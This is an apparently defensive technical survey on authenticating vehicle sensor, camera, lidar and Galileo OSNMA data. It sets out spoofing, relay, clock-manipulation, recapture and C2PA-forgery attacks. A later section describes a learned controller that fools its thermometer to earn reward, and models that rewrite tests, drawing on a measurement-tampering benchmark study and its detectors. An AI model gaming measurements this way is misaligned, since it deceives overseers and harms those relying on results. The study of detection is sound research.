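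Cena and colleagues give the example of wheel speed, which the anti-lock brakes need to prevent skidding. The dashboard also displays it, and the entertainment system may use it to adjust the music volume. If all three systems share one key, an intruder who infects the entertainment system can send false wheel speeds that the brakes will accept. MACsec, the security layer of Ethernet, and CANsec, its planned counterpart for CAN XL, have the same weakness when one sender serves several receivers.

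A separate key and message for each receiver would solve the problem, but the sender would have to know every receiver and transmit each reading several times. Switches that act as firewalls can block an infected unit's messages, but they cost more than a shared bus and add delay. SecOC also permits digital signatures, but these cannot be shortened as MACs can, and a typical elliptic-curve signature has 512 bits, which would fill eight classic CAN frames. Cena and colleagues consider computing signatures infeasible for ordinary control units that must send readings in real time.

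Their own proposal adds a chain of keys to the group MAC. The sender picks a random number Kₙ and hashes it again and again, so that

Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ).

The sender gives the last result, K₀, to all receivers through a secure procedure at the start. The first frame then carries K₁, the second K₂, and so on, each protected by the group MAC. A receiver hashes the key in the new frame and checks that the result matches the previous key. The infected entertainment system has K₁ after the first frame but cannot compute K₂, because that would require reversing the hash function. With 128-bit keys, an attacker computing 10¹⁵ hashes a second would need about 10¹⁶ years on average to find the next key.

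Lost frames do little harm in the middle of a chain. If the second and third frames disappear, the receiver hashes K₄ three times and compares the result with K₁. But one frame at the end of a chain carries both the last old key and the start of a new chain. A receiver that misses this frame rejects everything that follows until the sender sets the receiver up again. Cena and colleagues therefore run two chains, offset by half their length. In their example, with a reading every 10 milliseconds and chains of 1,023 keys, the sender stores 32 kilobytes and the receivers can lose up to 511 frames in a row, about five seconds of data.

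Sending each key in the same frame as the message it authenticates creates a weakness. An infected device that could hold a frame back could copy the frame's key into a false message. Cena and colleagues set this aside because no device on a simple bus can hold frames back, and they exclude attackers who rewire the vehicle. But if a receiver misses a genuine frame, an infected device that did receive it can resend its key with a false reading before the next genuine frame arrives. TESLA, the older protocol on which the scheme builds, avoids this by releasing each key only after a delay, but the brakes would then have to wait for the key before they could verify a wheel speed.

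The proposal is theoretical and leaves the frame format and performance tests to future work. A 128-bit key does not fit into a classic CAN frame.

### Camera data

Camera images travel on a different kind of link, usually CSI-2, a standard from the industry group MIPI Alliance for connecting an image sensor to the chip that processes its output. Ordinary CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixels. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that shops openly sell adapters that turn a computer's video output into a CSI-2 signal. Someone who plugs one in where the camera was can send video to the vehicle's computer, which will process it as the view of the road.

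MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* addresses this by having the components authenticate one another first. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a general standard for verifying devices' identities and setting up a secure session. An adapter without an accepted identity could not open a session. The camera then attaches MACs to its data, and the chip at the other end checks them. Bridges and other components in between need no keys and cannot alter the protected data undetected. However, if several computers receive the stream under one shared key, the group-key problem arises again. The framework also covers the control channel, through which an attacker might otherwise make the picture useless by changing a setting such as the exposure.

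Designers choose between two algorithm suites. The "efficiency" suite, meant for sensors with limited hardware, uses AES-CMAC and protects integrity only. The "performance" suite, meant for sensors with dedicated circuits, uses AES-GMAC with optional encryption. Each step in CMAC depends on the result of the previous one, so extra circuits cannot work on a single tag in parallel, as they can with GMAC.

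Designers also choose how often the camera sends a tag, for example with every packet or once per frame. A packet usually contains one line of the image. With a single tag per frame, the computer must receive the last line before it can verify the first, and one altered bit invalidates the whole picture. Tags on every packet let it verify each line on arrival and identify which lines were altered. For a frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels at ten bits per pixel, which takes up about 3 megabytes, a 16-byte tag on each line would add about 20 kilobytes, or less than 1 per cent.

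If designers also enable the framework's separate safety functions, the camera applies security first and then adds a checksum to detect transmission errors, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Service Extensions*. This order helps with diagnosis because electrical noise will normally make the checksum fail, whereas an attacker can recompute the checksum but not the MAC. A frame with a correct checksum and a wrong MAC therefore suggests tampering or mismatched keys.

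The framework also lets the camera protect only part of each frame. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Security Forum Kicks Off 2023 Education Program* lists five security variants, some of which cover the image data in "stride patterns", meaning at intervals. *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation* describes the strongest, SV-1, as full integrity protection with encryption, while SV-3 and SV-4 protect only part of the frame. If the tag covered every fourth line, the sensor would save about three quarters of the computation, but an attacker who knew the pattern could rewrite the other three quarters of the picture, which is more than enough to erase a pedestrian from a neural network's input. An unpredictable selection would be much stronger. If a quarter of the lines were chosen at random for each frame, an attacker who altered ten lines would escape detection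 only about 6 per cent of the time.

### The load at 30 frames a second

Jang's prototype gives an idea of the work involved. It joined a small Sony camera to a Raspberry Pi computer through a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. On the FPGA, Jang built a circuit for AES-CMAC, the algorithm in MIPI's efficiency suite. In tests and simulation, one frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels took about ten million clock cycles, or about four per pixel. At 30 frames a second, this comes to

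10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles a second.

The circuit would have had to run at 300 MHz or more, which was beyond its practical limit on that chip.

Jang concludes that general-purpose FPGAs cannot authenticate high-resolution video in real time and that cameras need dedicated cryptographic hardware. This conclusion is too broad to rest on one circuit on one inexpensive chip. At the hashing speed of Haider and Rinner's camera node, a frame of Jang's size would take about 19 milliseconds, well within the 33 available. The node would need a similar number of clock cycles, about 13 million, but its chip had a faster clock. Jang's advice to use dedicated hardware still holds for small sensors, where power and heat are limited. Synopsys' *MIPI CSE 2.0 Security Module* is a commercial design for such hardware.

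Jang also had to label each tag's packet as image data and change the receiving software to look for the tag, because the Raspberry Pi's receiver did not support the packet types that CSI-2 reserves for user-defined data.

### Authenticating single lidar points

Even when the wire is secure, the data may then pass through unverified software. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a vehicle in which the main driving software must give a small monitor evidence that its actions are safe. To continue straight ahead, the software submits a selection of lidar points. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance and are close enough together that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them. The software can leave out reflections from snowflakes, but it must not be able to invent points. The lidar therefore authenticates each point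 separately, so that the monitor can verify whichever points the software selects.

Jackson and colleagues had not built this authentication into their model car, but they timed four methods in a separate test. They do not name the hardware, so the timings are most useful for comparing the methods. Ed25519 is an elliptic-curve signature scheme, while RSA and DSS are older public-key schemes.

| Method | Sign 100 points | Sign and verify 100 points |
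|---|---|---|
| Hash with a shared secret | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Ed25519 | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms |
| RSA | 501.8 ms | 506.1 ms |
| DSS | 296.9 ms | 805.5 ms |

A lidar that scans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per scan, which is too little for 100 separate RSA or DSS signatures. Ed25519 would fit, and Jackson and colleagues consider it possibly viable, but they prefer the shared secret. The times in *TOUCAN* are of the same order, since 100 Chaskey tags would take the 84 MHz microcontroller about 1.2 milliseconds. The secret must be accessible only to the lidar and the monitor, not to the main software. Each tag would also have to cover a time or scan number. Otherwise, the main software could submit genuine points from when the road was still clear.

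A real lidar produces far more than 100 points per scan. At 300,000 points a second, the test hardware would need 1.8 seconds to sign each second of data with the shared-secret method and 16.8 seconds with Ed25519. Tagging points in groups of 100 would require a hundredth as many tags, but the main software would then have to pass on whole groups, including points from snowflakes, and mark which points the monitor should consider.

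## Authenticating satellite navigation signals

The delivery vehicle's lidar and computer can share a secret MAC key because they belong to the same vehicle, but a navigation satellite cannot safely share one with all its receivers. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has more than four billion users, according to the European Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). If every receiver held the key, anyone who extracted it from one could forge the signal for all the others.

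Digital signatures avoid this problem, but they are long and the link is slow. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) gives the relevant signal a data rate of 125 bits a second, of which about 20 carry authentication data. A single 512-bit signature would take 26 seconds to send at 20 bits a second, and a receiver needs data from at least four satellites to compute its position.

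OSNMA, operational since 24 July 2025, uses few signatures and relies mostly on short MACs. It adapts TESLA, the protocol on which Cena and colleagues built their key chain for vehicle networks. In TESLA, the sender publishes each MAC key only after receivers have the data and its MAC. Anyone can then use the key to make MACs, but a receiver with a correct clock no longer accepts new ones made with it.

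### How the delayed key works

Galileo divides its transmission into blocks of 30 seconds. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) describe the following procedure:

1. Before the service uses a chain of keys, the operator picks a random final key and works backwards from it. Each earlier key is Kᵢ = the first 128 bits of H(Kᵢ₊₁ ∥ tᵢ ∥ α), where H is a hash function, tᵢ is the start of the block in which Kᵢ will go out, and α is a random pattern that belongs to the chain.
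2. The operator signs the root key K₀, and the receiver checks this signature with Galileo's public key.
3. In one block, a satellite sends its navigation data, which describe its orbit and the error of its clock.
4. In the next block, it sends a tag, which is the first 40 bits of a MAC computed from the data, the time and the satellites' numbers.
5. In the block after that, it publishes the key for this tag. The receiver hashes the key back to one it has already verified, then recomputes the tag and compares.

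As in Cena and colleagues' chain, the published keys do not reveal the next key, and the receiver can compute a missed key from any later one. Checking a key takes one hash for each block since the last verified key, which is 120 hashes after an hour.

All satellites use the same chain, so one satellite can send tags for another's data. According to the European Union's *Galileo OSNMA SIS ICD* (2022), which specifies the broadcast format, 20 satellites sent authentication data. With 128-bit keys and 40-bit tags, each can send six tags and a key per block. The tags are longer than the 24-bit tags on the CAN bus. Someone guessing at random once a second would need about 35,000 years on average to match a 40-bit tag.

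### Why a slow clock lets in a forgery

Suppose a receiver's clock is 90 seconds slow and an attacker's transmitter overpowers the real satellites' signals. The attacker waits for Galileo to publish the key K, then uses it to make a tag for false data.

| True time | Galileo sends | Attacker sends | Receiver's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Genuine data | | 11:58:30 |
| 12:00:30 | Tag made with K | | 11:59:00 |
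| 12:01:00 | Key K | | 11:59:30 |
| 12:01:30 | Later data | False data marked 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 |
| 12:02:00 | Later tag | False tag made with K | 12:00:30 |
| 12:02:30 | Later key | Key K | 12:01:00 |

Every cryptographic check succeeds because K is a genuine key and the false tag matches the false data. The tag also arrived before Galileo published K, according to the receiver's clock. A receiver with a correct clock would reject the false data at 12:01:30 because its time stamp is 90 seconds old. A clock that runs fast is less dangerous because it makes genuine signals look old, so the receiver does not authenticate them.

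The guidelines therefore require the receiver to know the time to within 15 seconds before it uses ordinary tags, and to reject a signal whose time stamp differs from its own clock by 15 seconds or more. Together, these conditions keep the time stamp less than 30 seconds from the true time, so the attacker cannot learn the key first. For receivers with poorer clocks, Galileo also sends "slow" tags, whose keys it releases five minutes later. These tolerate a clock error of up to 165 seconds. A receiver with a larger clock error must not use OSNMA at all.

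The receiver cannot safely take this time from the satellites, because the signal might be a recording. It needs an outside source to make sure that the whole stream is not a replay (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*). That source can be a battery-powered clock or a secure network connection. GPS World's *It's Galileo Time* calculates how far a receiver's clock can drift from the frequency error of its crystal and the time since its last calibration. If the crystal is off by ten parts per million, the clock drifts by 0.86 seconds a day and uses up the 15 seconds in about 17 days, so the delivery vehicle would have to set its clock from a trusted source more often than that.

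### The distance is not authenticated

The receiver computes its position from the navigation message and from the time at which each signal arrives. For satellite j, the measured distance is

ρⱼ = |x − xⱼ| + cb,

where x is the receiver's position, xⱼ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. The navigation message supplies xⱼ. With four satellites, the receiver has four equations for the three coordinates of x and for b. OSNMA authenticates the data behind xⱼ but not ρⱼ, so the European Union's guidelines warn that a position computed from authenticated data "cannot be considered authenticated".

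An attacker can exploit this gap by relaying signals, without forging anything. Suppose the attacker receives the satellites' signals at position a and retransmits them near the vehicle with a total delay τ. The measured distances become |a − xⱼ| + c(b + τ). Because τ is the same for every satellite, solving the equations gives position a and a clock offset of b + τ. The vehicle's receiver then reports the location of the attacker's antenna, even though every tag is valid. An attacker who can delay each satellite's signal separately has more control over the reported position, since each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to that satellite's measured distance.

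The clock check would normally reject a recording from the previous day, but it does not stop a relay that takes a fraction of a second. The guidelines recommend further checks that might reveal a relay, such as looking for unusual signal strength or sudden jumps in the computed time, or using several antennas to measure where the signals come from. The tags can also help, because nobody can predict their bits. An attacker who wants a signal to seem to arrive early must start sending each bit before fully receiving it, and wrong guesses can make the tag check fail.

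### Attacks on the receiver's clock

In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker controls both the radio signal and the receiver's reference clock. An attacker may be able to change the clock if the receiver takes the time from a network server without authentication, or if its time-setting commands are unprotected. The revised paper includes experiments from 2026.

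A Septentrio receiver with its tolerance set to 30 seconds, twice the limit in the guidelines, rejected a recording when the delay exceeded that tolerance. After the researchers set its reference clock back, it authenticated signals 150 seconds old and displayed a difference of only 0.061 seconds between clock and signal. A u-blox receiver authenticated a recording more than two days old.

They then forged signals for locations they had chosen, using keys that Galileo had already published. The forged time must be in the past because the attack needs published keys. The u-blox receiver authenticated the forged signals in all four trials, which had target dates from August 2023 to July 2026. It reported the chosen locations, with altitudes within 8 metres of the target. In a further test, two open-source programs processed forged signals on two frequencies for an hour, and at least four satellites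 remained authenticated throughout.

These attacks depend on the receiver's clock being wrong, not on breaking the cryptography. The guidelines already warn that security depends on the source of the time, but the study shows that the clock can be wrong in commercial products. The study provides less evidence about attacks on a moving vehicle, because the researchers worked in a controlled environment and, at the highest transmitter setting they tried, the forgery succeeded consistently only up to 4 metres away. They note that stronger equipment would extend this range.

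Wang and colleagues recommend that receivers use a trusted time source, reject implausible backward jumps in time, and switch off OSNMA authentication when they cannot trust the time. Receivers that get the time from a network should use Network Time Security, an authenticated protocol, and time-setting commands should require authorisation. A tighter time tolerance would also help, but would require calibrating the clock more often. They also suggest changing Galileo so that satellites over different regions publish different keys, and a key from one region could not be used to forge a position in another.

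### Delay, bandwidth and missing satellites

OSNMA takes about 16 per cent of the data rate of its signal. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* states that this does not affect ordinary navigation, because the authentication data fill fields that were previously reserved. The main cost is waiting. For an optimised receiver, the European Union's service document gives the times within which 95 per cent of starts produce a first position from authenticated data:

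| What the receiver has stored | Ordinary tags | Slow tags |
|---|---|---|
| Public key and a verified chain key | 130 s | 460 s |
| Public key only | 300 s | 520 s |
| Neither | up to 6 hours | up to 6 hours |

A delivery vehicle that had stored both keys overnight and set off at once at 30 kilometres an hour could travel about a kilometre before getting its first authenticated position. The satellites broadcast the public key only every six hours, so a vehicle without it may have to wait that long unless it can download the key over the internet.

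The receiver does not have to wait for a key each time it computes a position. Once it has authenticated a satellite's data, it can combine them with new distance measurements for as long as the data remain valid. Its position can therefore be current even if it has not yet received the key to check the tag for the newest data.

Public keys can also be replaced or revoked. To check new keys, the receiver stores the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash computed from sixteen entries through successive layers of hashing. The satellites send each new public key with four other hashes, and the receiver combines them with the key and checks that the result equals the stored root. The operator expects the tree to last more than ten years, but the receiver can get a new root only from the internet. The operator announces planned key changes at least 48 hours ahead, but may announce a revocation up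 to 30 hours after it happens. The satellites also broadcast a status flag, which can signal that receivers should stop using OSNMA before that notice arrives.

A receiver that accepts only authenticated data can use fewer satellites. OSNMA does not yet cover GPS, the US system, which many receivers use together with Galileo. Within Galileo, the service document specifies that tags for at least four satellites in view will go out within 30 seconds at least 95 per cent of the time, and tags for all satellites in view within ten minutes 80 per cent of the time. These figures do not account for buildings that block the sky, so performance is likely to be worse for a vehicle in a city street.

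### Permitted uses and planned services

The service document restricts OSNMA to uses that are not safety-critical, unless it is used alongside certified or otherwise legally approved systems designed for the purpose. It excludes any use in which poor performance could injure someone. The delivery vehicle could therefore use OSNMA by itself to record where it delivered a parcel, but not to decide where to steer. The European Union has no plans to certify receivers, so whether a product implements the checks correctly depends on its manufacturer.

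Adoption of OSNMA has begun where someone may later dispute a position or time. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the European Union must have a smart tachograph that records driving times and uses OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre also mentions a timing product for critical infrastructure, a chip for wearables and trackers, and a Romanian requirement for new patrol vessels. The agency that runs the service published this account for the service's first anniversary, and it gives no figures for attacks detected or missed.

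Galileo's operator plans to add authentication for GPS navigation data. A separate Signal Authentication Service, not yet available as of July 2026, will authenticate the distance measurement using an encrypted component of the signal on another frequency, which a forger cannot generate without the key. A later service, for the second generation of satellites, will authenticate both signals and data. The service document lists neither as working in real time. Detecting a relay that repeats the encrypted signal unchanged would probably still require other means, such as an accurate clock.

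### What each result should mean to the vehicle

"Authenticated" means that the orbit and clock data came from Galileo unaltered, provided that the receiver's own clock was right. The software that combines the vehicle's sensors should therefore also receive the source of the receiver's time, and ignore the result if that source is untrusted. Authentication makes forgery by someone without control of the clock very unlikely, but it is almost no evidence against a relay, because relayed data pass the check about as often as genuine data. The software should therefore not assume a smaller position error when the data are authenticated, and it should still compare the position with wheel speeds, motion sensors and the vehicle's previous path.

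The status "not yet authenticated" is normal after the receiver starts or the vehicle leaves a tunnel, and it is permanent for satellites that OSNMA does not cover. It does not by itself indicate an attack, so the software can treat the data like data from an ordinary receiver. But an attacker can cause this status by jamming Galileo and forging GPS. If the vehicle has had authenticated satellites for an hour and then loses all of them under an open sky while GPS remains strong, the software should trust the position less than it would after an ordinary start.

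"Failed" means that a tag, key or signature did not match. The receiver must discard the item and report the failure. Ordinary reception errors are unlikely to be the cause, since the receiver checks tags only on data that have already passed a checksum, but the service document describes rare cases in which a status flag differs between two frequencies and a genuine tag fails. A single failure therefore justifies dropping that satellite's new data, and repeated failures across several satellites justify no longer relying on the receiver. If the signal's time disagrees with the clock, either could be wrong, and the vehicle should not correct its clock from the satellites until an independent source shows which is wrong.

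## Genuine readings of a false scene

A relayed navigation signal passes every cryptographic check and still produces a wrong position. Signed readings from a camera, a lidar or a thermometer have the same weakness, which a short argument explains:

1. A valid signature shows that a device with a particular key signed the data.
2. The device reports the light, heat or other energy that reaches its sensor.
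3. Someone who has neither the key nor access to the device's electronics can shape that energy.
4. A valid signature therefore does not establish that the reading is true.

Apple's claim for its signed photographs extends only to the second step. According to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), a reference image confirms what the sensor recorded at the moment of capture.

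A signature check can still be useful, but how useful depends on how much harder it is to stage a scene than to edit a file. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 photographs, of which 900 are genuine, 90 are digital forgeries and 10 are photographs of a doctored picture on a screen. If the genuine photographs and the 10 photographs of a screen come from signing cameras, the check removes the 90 digital forgeries, and the share of false pictures falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if the forgers start photographing their forgeries on a screen with signing cameras too, all 1,000 pictures pass and the share is back at 10 per cent.

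### The Nikon Z6III

The second step assumes that the device signs only what its own sensor measured. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign pictures under the C2PA standard. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. At the time, Nikon still described the signing function as a beta version.

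Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, had found the flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the method. Horshack copied a raw file from a camera without the signing function onto the memory card of a Z6III that had it. He then had the Z6III blend this file with a black frame, which left the copied picture visible, and the Z6III signed the result without his having to break any cryptography.

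PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes Nikon's notice of 5 September, which confirmed a problem without identifying it and said that "the service has been temporarily suspended while we work diligently to resolve the issue". Horshack also produced a signed picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, which he had made with generative AI and written into Nikon's raw format. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that this was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. The suspension had not prevented it, because it only stopped new users from installing certificates.

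Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon later announced it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces a notice in which the company apologised and promised to prevent a recurrence. Revocation works only where someone checks for it, and heise online's *Photo news* notes that other verification sites continued to accept the forged pictures. Revocation also affects honest photographers. When a thief steals a key, investigators can sometimes keep pictures signed before the theft valid, but the Z6III had this flaw from the day the signing function arrived, so no date separates safe pictures from doubtful ones.

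Tamper detection would not have exposed the forgeries, because Horshack used an unmodified camera with Nikon's own firmware. It addresses a different attack, in which a forger takes the sensor out of one phone and signs false pictures with it in other equipment. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains that Apple's servers prevent this by checking that the sensor's key and the phone's key belong together. Signing inside the sensor would prevent the Nikon forgery, since a file on a memory card never passes through the sensor. Neither measure protects against a false scene in front of the lens.

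### A camera pointed at a screen

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that when Apple published its design, developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that a user could photograph a screen. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues had already studied this attack, which they call recapture, in *Scoop* (2025). In one of their examples, the attacker edits a wallet out of a photograph, displays the result on a television and photographs the television with a signing camera.

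Forty-three students each tried to tell original photographs from recaptured ones on a laptop. They saw 8 originals and 8 recaptures, which were photographs of a high-quality television that filled the frame. The students knew that some were recaptures but classified only 50.15 per cent correctly, about the same as guessing. The sample was young and came from one university, but an unsuspecting viewer would be unlikely to do better.

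Scoop, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, uses a camera that measures the distance to each part of the scene by timing light that it emits, as a lidar does. The camera signs this depth map together with the picture. Most flat surfaces are walls and floors, so looking for flatness is not enough, and the viewer's software also runs a neural network that estimates depth from the colour picture alone. If a television shows a street and its frame is out of view, the network estimates the depth of a street, but the depth sensor measures a flat panel. Scoop divides the measured map into surfaces, compares each one with the estimate, and highlights those that do not match.

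The researchers collected 122 scenes, including 78 recaptures from televisions, a projector and cardboard cutouts. They report an accuracy of 94.81 per cent with an iPhone and 74.03 per cent with a Samsung phone, whose depth sensor was of a less reliable type and lacked factory calibration. They give false-alarm rates of 0.02 per cent for the iPhone and 17.78 per cent for the Samsung, but the iPhone figure is probably a slip. The Samsung rate matches 8 false alarms in about 45 ordinary scenes, and a single false alarm in that many scenes would be about 2 per cent, or 0.02 as a fraction.

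Even a 2 per cent false-positive rate is high when recaptures are rare. If 1 photograph in 1,000 were a recapture, the software would flag about 23 of every 1,000, and 22 of those would be genuine. Liu and colleagues present Scoop as an aid for a human viewer, who can look at the highlighted region and judge, but a vehicle's planner has no human to make that check.

Depth data rules out most flat displays of a scene with depth, but not a three-dimensional model of the right shape or a screen showing something flat, such as a doctored contract. The phones' depth sensors also reached only about 8 metres. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the camera hardware, so they did not test attacks that feed false light to the depth sensor.

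Signed time and location data help expose a false scene when the picture implies a time or place. A photograph that supposedly shows a protest in Paris is suspect if the camera was in Lyon. But many pictures imply neither, satellite positioning often fails indoors, and an attacker can forge its signals. A determined attacker can also take the screen to Paris and photograph it there, so that the signed location matches the scene.

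### Marked objects and injected pulses

A sticker on a traffic sign causes a different kind of error. The camera accurately records the sign and the sticker, but a neural network gives the picture the wrong label, so the vehicle may treat a stop sign as something else. Depth data does not help, because the sign is where the lidar measures it. A signature on the picture does not help either, because the picture is already accurate. If the camera unit ran the network and signed only the label, it would be signing the wrong one.

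Khan and colleagues sort such attacks into 20 methods. They include patterns on road surfaces that mislead lane detection, cargo on a car's roof that hides the car from a lidar detector, and objects wrapped in metal foil that deceive radar. Laser pulses that create phantom points differ because they falsify the measurement itself. In 41 of the 48 studies they surveyed, the attacker altered the scene or the raw sensor signal before a device could sign anything.

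Some attacks are more practical than others. Those that work without knowledge of the victim's software mostly target cameras, while studies of lidar and radar usually assume the attacker fully knows the perception model. The filters in car cameras also make some laser attacks harder. They block light above roughly 700 nanometres, so a laser spot that people can't see, at 830 to 980 nanometres, needs far more power to appear in the image.

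### Deceiving several sensors at once

When a system uses several kinds of sensor, an attacker must manipulate several kinds of energy so that the readings agree. A pedestrian printed on a board may deceive a camera, but a lidar measures the shape of the board. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor therefore often recommend sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues count 16 papers that propose such defences, and complain that the proposals are often made without testing whether the fusion software would withstand the attack.

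Only seven of the studies attack fused perception or positioning, and Khan and colleagues list four that attack several sensors together. Zhu and colleagues (2024) used objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time, and Cao and colleagues (2021) made objects that neither camera nor lidar detects. The survey's table records physical tests for both, but none for an attack by Zhang and colleagues (2022) on positioning that uses lidar and satellite signals. The fourth reference is to a study by Tu and colleagues that, according to the same table, concerns only lidar. Khan and colleagues probably meant a later paper by Tu on both camera and lidar, for which the table also records no physical test.

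At most two of the four coordinated attacks have been tested outside simulation. By the survey's count, 15 of all 48 studies included real-world tests and fewer tested under varied weather and light, although its table lists test conditions for more than 15. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of real-world tests partly to the need for expensive equipment, a closed track and access to fusion software that manufacturers rarely share.

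Their own demonstration does not fill the gap. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and placed a matching cluster of points in the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than its 0.43 for a real car in the scene. But the detector was PointPillars, which the survey describes elsewhere as an algorithm for lidar points. If it did not use the camera images, the test shows only that a lidar detector can mistake a fake cluster of points for a pedestrian.

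Khan and colleagues estimate that a physical version would also need the camera and lidar signals to coincide to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, roughly the width of a pedestrian, so with a longer delay the two phantoms would no longer overlap. An object whose shape deceives both sensors needs no timing, which may be why physical tests exist for objects but not for synchronised signals.

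### A true report of a condition that the owner created

A sensor's owner can also mislead everyone who relies on it while the sensor reports correct readings. Suppose the delivery vehicle carries chilled food, and the customer pays only if a signed temperature record stays below 5 °C. The driver switches off the cooling to save fuel and puts an ice pack next to the thermometer. The thermometer signs a correct measurement of the air around it, from which the customer wrongly infers that the food stayed cold.

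Simmons's solution for the seismometer left the same gap, because the host country could still interfere with the ground. Tamper detection does not reveal the ice pack, because nobody has opened the device, and the vehicle's reported location is also correct. A second thermometer helps only if it is somewhere the ice pack does not cool, for instance inside a food package chosen at random. The remedy is to measure closer to whatever matters, in places the owner cannot easily influence.

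### When the learned system changes the measurement

The learned system itself may change the temperature around the thermometer. Suppose a neural network controls the vehicle's cooling and fans, and its designers train it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The network earns 100 points for every hour in which the thermometer reads below 5 °C, and loses points for the energy it uses. It loses 20 points for cooling the whole compartment, which leaves 80, but only 2 for blowing a little cold air straight at the thermometer, which leaves 98. If the network ever tries the second method during training, training will strengthen that behaviour, and the food will spoil while the recorded temperatures stay below 5 °C.

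*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls this measurement tampering, which it defines as a system subverting several measurements of a desired outcome so that the outcome appears to have happened when it has not. In its example, a programming model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, and it changes the tests instead of fixing the code. This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive, as long as changing the measurement earns more reward than achieving the outcome.

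A signature does not prevent this. Write y for the true temperature of the food, a for the controller's action and m for the reading. The reading depends on both, so

m = f(y, a),

and the thermometer then computes Sign(K, m). The controller's action enters the reading before the signature does, so the signature is valid whatever the action was. Signing does stop the controller from changing the number on its way to the computer that calculates the reward. Once that route is closed, the controller can still act on the air.

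Adding thermometers can remove the advantage of falsifying the record. If tampering with each one subtracts 2 points, tampering with ten subtracts 20, as much as cooling the whole compartment. This works only if the thermometers are far enough apart that one stream of air cannot reach them all.

Roger and colleagues looked for a way to detect tampering when all the measurements are already false. They built four collections of text examples. In the simplest, a short Python program starts with a diamond in a vault, and lines of code representing a robber and a protector then change the contents. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector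 has rewritten the functions that report shine and description.

The other collections follow the same pattern:

- stories, written by GPT-4, in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may forge the evidence that an auditor checks
- texts rewritten under a list of conditions, where a similar rewrite can imitate the effect of the condition in question
- programs that may pass their tests without being correct, such as an "add" function that returns 2x and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2

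Each collection has a trusted part, simple enough for people to be sure the measurements are right, and an untrusted part, where some measurements are wrong and nobody has marked which. The detector has to give real successes higher scores than false ones. The researchers scored it by the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

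One of their better methods relies on failed tampering. A language model first learns to predict all the measurements. The researchers then train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to recognise cases in which the measurements contradict one another. A contradiction suggests that someone tampered with some of the measurements and missed the rest. The researchers hope the probe will also respond when the tampering succeeded completely.

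This worked in part. On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines. The paper's text states that none of them came close to a model trained on the true answers, but its summary table lists all four as having done so. On the stories, the probe for contradictions was the best method but far from perfect, and it also beat the baselines on the rewritten texts. No method made a significant difference on the programs with tests, which are the case closest to ordinary practice.

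These early experiments used small models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers constructed the discrepancies themselves instead of having an AI system tamper, and none of the data came from a physical sensor. The results show that a model's internal numbers can contain usable evidence of tampering, but not how well a detector would work on a controller that had learned to tamper in training. Such a controller might also leave fewer contradictions for a detector to learn from, since training would reward only the attempts in which every thermometer read below 5 °C.

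## Testing a sensor with a secret physical signal

A system can check whether a sensor's readings respond to the real world by making a small random change and looking for its effect in the readings. An attacker who cannot predict the change will often fail to fake its effect in time. A sensor that emits light, sound or a magnetic field can vary what it emits. For other sensors, a vehicle's controller can add small secret variations to the steering or throttle.

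### Silence at random moments

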